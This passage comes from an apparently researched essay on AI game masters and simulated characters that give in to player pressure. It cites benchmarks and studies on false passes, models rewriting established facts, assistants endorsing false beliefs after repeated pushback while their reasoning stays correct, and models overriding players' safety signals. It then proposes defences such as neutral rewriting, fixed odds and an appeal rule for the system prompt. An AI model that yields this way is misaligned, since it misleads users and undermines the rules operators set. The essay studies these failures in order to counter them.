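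GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of false passes and DeepSeek-V3.2 the lowest. Models released since may do better, but newer models in this set did not always beat older ones. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, which skipped 16.73% of required rolls, and both did much worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini, which skipped 6.01%. The two models that Chen and colleagues classed as reasoning models had no advantage. Models also had different weaknesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way most often to claims of expertise, which hardly affected Claude Sonnet 5.

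The comparison between wordings is fair because all four versions use the same scene. The overall failure rate is less meaningful because it depends heavily on which model wrote the samples. Models failed on 17.00% of the samples Gemini wrote and 2.11% of those GPT-5.4 wrote. Gemini's arguments may have been more persuasive, but its scenes also seem to have been harder to judge. Even with neutral wording, models skipped 6.71% of required rolls in Gemini's scenes and 0.34% in GPT-5.4's.

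Some of the "irrelevant" reasoning is also partly relevant. In one scene, a player trying to lift a key from a bootlegger's pocket argues that the loud jazz and shaking dance floor will hide the tug. A human game master might well accept that and lower the difficulty, but the model makes the mistake of letting the argument replace the roll.

The scoring may also have counted some strict answers as lenient. Under the prompt's rules, impossible actions fail automatically, but the scored answer recorded only whether an action needed a roll. An answer of "no roll" for the surface-tension jump would therefore count as lenient even if the model had classed the jump as impossible, in which case the player would fall. Each answer included a short reason, so researchers could check how often this happened.

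The benchmark has other limits. Each test is a single ruling, so the player never gets to reply. The routine actions involve no obstacle or danger, so the near-zero rate of false checks doesn't show how models treat slightly risky actions. Chen and colleagues also left out social skills such as persuasion and intimidation because human game masters disagree about them, so the results don't apply to a detective talking his way past a guard.

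### How free passes add up

A long game gives the player many chances to get a free pass. If a model skips 9.26% of required rolls and each ruling is independent, the chance of at least one free pass in 20 checks is

1 − (1 − 0.0926)²⁰ ≈ 0.86

or 86%. The player would get about two free passes on average.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has run those 20 checks in one game. Rulings in a real game aren't independent. A model that accepts an argument once may accept it again, and a player who finds a phrase that works will reuse it. Players also don't use the four wordings equally often, and they play with one model, not an average of 22. The same calculation gives 52% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 99% for GPT-5.4.

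A free pass also doesn't always change the outcome. If a proper roll would have succeeded 60% of the time, skipping it rescues the player only in the other 40% of cases. At the average rate, the chance of at least one such rescue in 20 checks is about 53%, which is still high for a game in which one failed jump should be able to end the story.

### When the player keeps objecting

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested narrators against a difficult player over many turns. The researchers turned 100 film synopses into games, each with a record of established facts and a set of plot rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash played someone who knew only what the character could know but tried to rush ahead in the plot or accused people without enough evidence. A separate check compared each narrator reply with the record. Games could last up to 100 turns but ended at the first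 confirmed conflict.

The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a conflict in only 42% of games. If the risk was the same on every turn, the chance of a conflict was about 4% per turn. The most common problem was a contradicted fact, in 40% to 68% of games depending on the model. Ma and colleagues give the example of a player who learns that the only key is inside a locked room and replies, "I already took the key yesterday." Many models respond by rewriting the past so that the player has the key.

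The narrator could block a player's action, but to pass this test it had to acknowledge the attempt and explain the result, roughly as a good game master does. The test measures contradictions rather than leniency, so a narrator that forgets a fact and harms the player as a result also fails. Because the game stops at the first conflict, the study can't show whether a tenth objection works better than the first.

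There is more direct evidence that simulated people give way too easily. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues had language models play people with a given opinion about a claim, then tried to change that opinion over four turns. One persuader was GPT-5, and the other just repeated a sentence saying that the claim was true, or that it was false. On a scale from 0 to 1, the characters' opinions moved 0.076 further after repetition than after GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 hardly changed the character's opinion, while repetition moved it from 0.03 to 0.92.

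Simulated students may have a similar weakness. They are supposed to hold a particular misconception until a teacher addresses it. But in a case study in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), the student switched to the correct answer even when the teacher's feedback didn't fit the misconception. Being corrected seemed to prompt the simulator to solve the problem afresh. A model playing a guard might likewise open the gate because the detective sounds as if he has made a good point.

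*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested similar pressure in negotiation, with buyer models facing sellers who begged, insulted them or refused nearly every offer. GPT-5.4 kept some of the available gain against the begging seller, much less against the insulting one and almost nothing against the unyielding one. A buyer trained by reinforcement learning did more than three times as well against insults as the most capable reasoning models. This suggests that training can help a model resist pressure when there is a measurable result to reward, though a buyer that gets a good price isn't necessarily a realistic character.

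Studies of assistants suggest that persistence matters too. For *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues simulated a user who holds a false belief and argues for it for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. The share of questions on which four commercial models ended up endorsing the false belief rose steeply:

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
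| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

A small part of each figure, 2 to 8 percentage points, comes from questions the model got wrong before any pushback. The models resisted more when the user defended a stereotype, but by turn 25 they had still given in on 20% to 62% of those questions.

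Tang, Wei and colleagues analysed cases where a model gave in to a user and its reasoning could be read. In 50% to 89% of these cases, the reasoning still contained the correct position. If game masters behave the same way, reminding the model of the rule may not be enough, because its reasoning can include the fact that the detective should have a broken leg and its reply can still let him run. But the users in these cases argued about facts in the real world. In a story, the narrator can make the player right by changing the facts, so a model may give in even more easily.

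### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tracks how severe an outcome remains while the player argues about it. A model could weaken a ruling without withdrawing it, by turning a broken leg into a sprain, sending a doctor along the track in the next scene, or offering another roll. If an action has a 35% chance of success and the model grants a second roll after half of failed first rolls, the player succeeds 46% of the time.

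To measure this, researchers could start many games just after a failed roll has broken the detective's leg. A scripted player would then behave in one of four ways for ten turns:

- He carries on with the story without comment.
- He repeats that the ruling was unfair.
- He gives a new but irrelevant reason each time.
- He points out a real mistake, in games where the ruling overlooked an established fact.

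At set points, the detective would have to cross the yard. Judges who couldn't see the player's objections would rate how much the injury limits him and note any convenient rescue. Comparison with a player who makes no comment is essential, because the injury may fade as the session goes on even without objections. The games with a real mistake would show whether a model that resists pressure also ignores valid corrections.

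About 140 games per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in withdrawn injuries from 20% to 35%. A similar test for characters could compare a trainee who repeats the same advice to a patient with one who responds to the patient's actual worry.

### Complaints about the game itself

When a player steps outside the fiction, the right response depends on what they want. Someone who says that a scene is distressing should be able to stop it at once, regardless of any dice roll. Someone playing for fun can reasonably have an easier game if they ask for one. But in a training exercise, the instructor should control the difficulty, because a trainee who can make a simulated patient cooperate by complaining to the model will not learn to deal with resistance.

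Models can hold a role too rigidly or drop it too easily. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to look for behaviour that makes a model break its assigned role. One role was a game antagonist instructed to maintain menace, stay in character, respect the player's safety signals and keep the intensity suited to the genre. In eight-turn conversations, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B overrode the safety signals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character.

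Ghate and colleagues tested five roles, which also included a tutor and a job interviewer, and found that failures clustered where the model had to withhold help the user was asking for. A game master who refuses to undo an injury is in a similar position. But the researchers deliberately searched for users who would cause trouble, so their results show which failures are possible, not how often ordinary players would cause them.

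When a player says "I've had an awful week, please don't kill him", it is hard to tell whether they are upset or only want to win. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with yielding in the study by Tang, Wei and colleagues, where models weakened their position in 44.3% of the turns that used one. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when a model was already starting to yield.

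One solution is to handle such a request openly and apply any change only to later play. The operator's software could pause the story and offer a gentler setting or a way out of the scene, while leaving the earlier ruling in the record unless the player chooses to remove it. This would let players choose a gentler game without the model softening a harsh one because it mistook a grumble for a request. Nobody seems to have tested this approach.

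### Retry, erase and edit

Many players don't need to argue, because they can replace or delete the outcome themselves. According to AI Dungeon's help page on playing the game, the Retry button generates a different version of the latest output, and players can choose among the versions after several retries. Erase removes the last action, whether the player or the AI wrote it, while Undo can go back to the start of the story. Players can also click on the AI's text, rewrite it and have the model continue from the new version. AI Dungeon's *Erase to Here* describes a command that deletes everything after a chosen point.

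A player can use these buttons to get around even a very harsh narrator. Suppose the model kills the detective in nine out of ten versions of a scene. A player who generates seven versions has a 52% chance of seeing the detective live in at least one. With the edit function the chance is 100%, because the player can write that the detective survived.

This isn't a fault in the model, and it may not be a fault at all. The AI Dungeon guidebook calls the player the "main character and director" of the story and recommends these tools for controlling the action. They also help players repair mistakes. For example, AI Dungeon's guide to its models warns that players who want Wayfarer Small 2 to write in the third person may have to retry more often than with other models. But retrying can also bring the detective back to life, so players on AI Dungeon can reject consequences even from the models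 that Latitude trained to be unforgiving.

An operator who wants consequences to last has to restrict the retry and edit buttons as well as train the model. Retry could reword the scene but keep the stored ruling, and edits could change the text but not the record, as long as the program doesn't update the record from the text.

### Hiding the rhetoric from the adjudicator

If persuasive wording causes false passes, one remedy is to remove it before the adjudicator sees it. Bicking's game Intra has a model rewrite each message as a plain attempt. "My years on the railways make this trivial, so I swing up easily" would become "the detective tries to grab the ladder". A program could then look up his climbing skill on the character sheet, so that expertise counts if he has it.

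The *Call of Cthulhu* results suggest that perfect rewriting would lower the average rate of false passes for irrelevant reasoning from 17.05% to about 3.63%, the rate seen with neutral wording. For GPT-5.4, the rate would fall from 43% to 8%. Chen and colleagues didn't test a rewriter, so these are best-case estimates. The model that does the rewriting also reads the player's argument, and could include the argument's conclusion in the rewrite as a fact.

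The rewriter could also remove too much. If the player writes that the detective ties himself to the signal mast before leaning out, the rope should affect the ruling. The rewriter therefore has to keep the method and equipment while dropping claims about how well the action will go.

This defence doesn't work for social actions, where the player's words are the action, because a guard can't judge a bribe or an apology he never hears. The system can instead have someone other than the guard decide whether it worked. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested something close to this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and say when someone succeeds. Eight models judged whether a reply had changed the poster's mind, first while playing the poster and then as an outside observer.

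All eight models were harder to persuade as observers than when playing the poster. That supports using a separate adjudicator, but the models overcorrected. While playing the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed to persuade the real person. As an observer, it accepted only 17% of those, but it also rejected 76% of the replies that had succeeded, up from 16%. It made about as many mistakes as before, because the change mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

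### Fixing the odds before the plea

A ruling is harder to argue with if the system makes it before the player starts arguing, for instance with a difficulty table and a stored roll. Epstein found that written rules make rulings more repeatable, but his scripted players never protested. No study seems to have tested whether a model sticks to fixed odds when a player keeps arguing.

The closest test is again by Moore and colleagues, who built a second kind of character whose opinions are stored outside the language model. A model breaks each message into claims and rates their relevance and style. Fixed equations then adjust the character's beliefs, and a model writes the reply. This character's opinions moved 0.069 less in response to bare repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, whereas the ordinary characters' opinions had moved more in response to repetition than to arguments.

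Describing the same network of beliefs in the prompt, without the equations, didn't help. A character with that description overreacted to repetition by 0.098, slightly more than one without it. So the benefit seems to come from having a program update the beliefs. Similarly, PatientAct's trust gate worked better than putting the whole profile in the prompt.

The evidence that the new character is more realistic is mixed. A model that rated how human the conversations seemed gave the new character 81 out of 100, about the same as real people and well above the 65 for an ordinary character. But when Moore and colleagues compared its changes of opinion with those of real participants, it was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary characters.

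A program can also make pressure backfire, as it often does with people. In the simulator from *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), each character has a hidden type of resistance, and explicit rules make it resist more when the persuader gives orders or repeats an argument. The paper argues that ordinary role-play prompts can't produce this reliably. For a guard, the rule might be that each repeated demand lowers his trust, while a warrant or a relevant fact raises it, so the player could still persuade him, but not by repeating the same demand.

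### Appeals on new facts

If rulings are fixed, there needs to be some way to correct mistaken ones. One proposal is to let the player appeal only by naming a rule or an established fact that the ruling overlooked. The player could appeal with "You forgot that the wagon had stopped" if the record shows that it had, but not with "I already took the key yesterday" when the record contains no such event. A new argument isn't enough, since the mistaken user in *SPINE* had one on every turn.

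A separate model that hasn't seen the dispute could decide whether to change the outcome. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether this kind of fresh start helps, using multiple-choice questions. Eight models answered a question and then saw an opposing argument, either as a user's follow-up or side by side with their own answer for a neutral comparison. The table shows how often they switched answers, averaged over the models. In the last row, the follow-up contained no argument, only "The answer should be" and the other option.

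| How the model saw the objection | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral comparison, with full argument | 31% | 56% |
| User's follow-up, with full argument | 45% | 66% |
| User's follow-up, flat assertion | 76% | 93% |

A good result is a low number in the first column and a high one in the second. The neutral comparison had the widest gap, so it was best at separating good objections from bad ones. It still rejected some corrections that the models accepted in conversation, so a fairer appeal system could leave more of a game master's real mistakes in place. One model, GPT-4o mini, also switched more often in the neutral comparison than in conversation. All eight models are now old, and a question with one right answer is simpler than a disputed jump.

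The flat assertion persuaded models far more often than a full argument did. But in the *Call of Cthulhu* benchmark, simply declaring success was the least effective of the three persuasive wordings. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but insistence alone may work better after a ruling than before it. If so, an appeal should include the fact the player cites but not how confidently or how often the player said it.

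An operator could put the procedure in the system prompt:

> A player may appeal a ruling by naming a rule or an established fact that you overlooked. Check the record. If the player is right, rule again with it included and keep the original roll. If not, say which fact is missing and continue the story. Do not change a ruling because the player repeats the appeal, sounds confident or is disappointed. If the player asks to stop or soften the content, do not treat that as an appeal; pause the story and help them.

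This wording is an untested illustration, and a model that gives in to pressure may also give in when it applies the procedure. Having a program check the record, and reopen the ruling only if it finds the fact the player cites, would be safer. The record then has to be complete, because if the system never stored that the wagon had stopped, it will reject a player who remembers the scene correctly.
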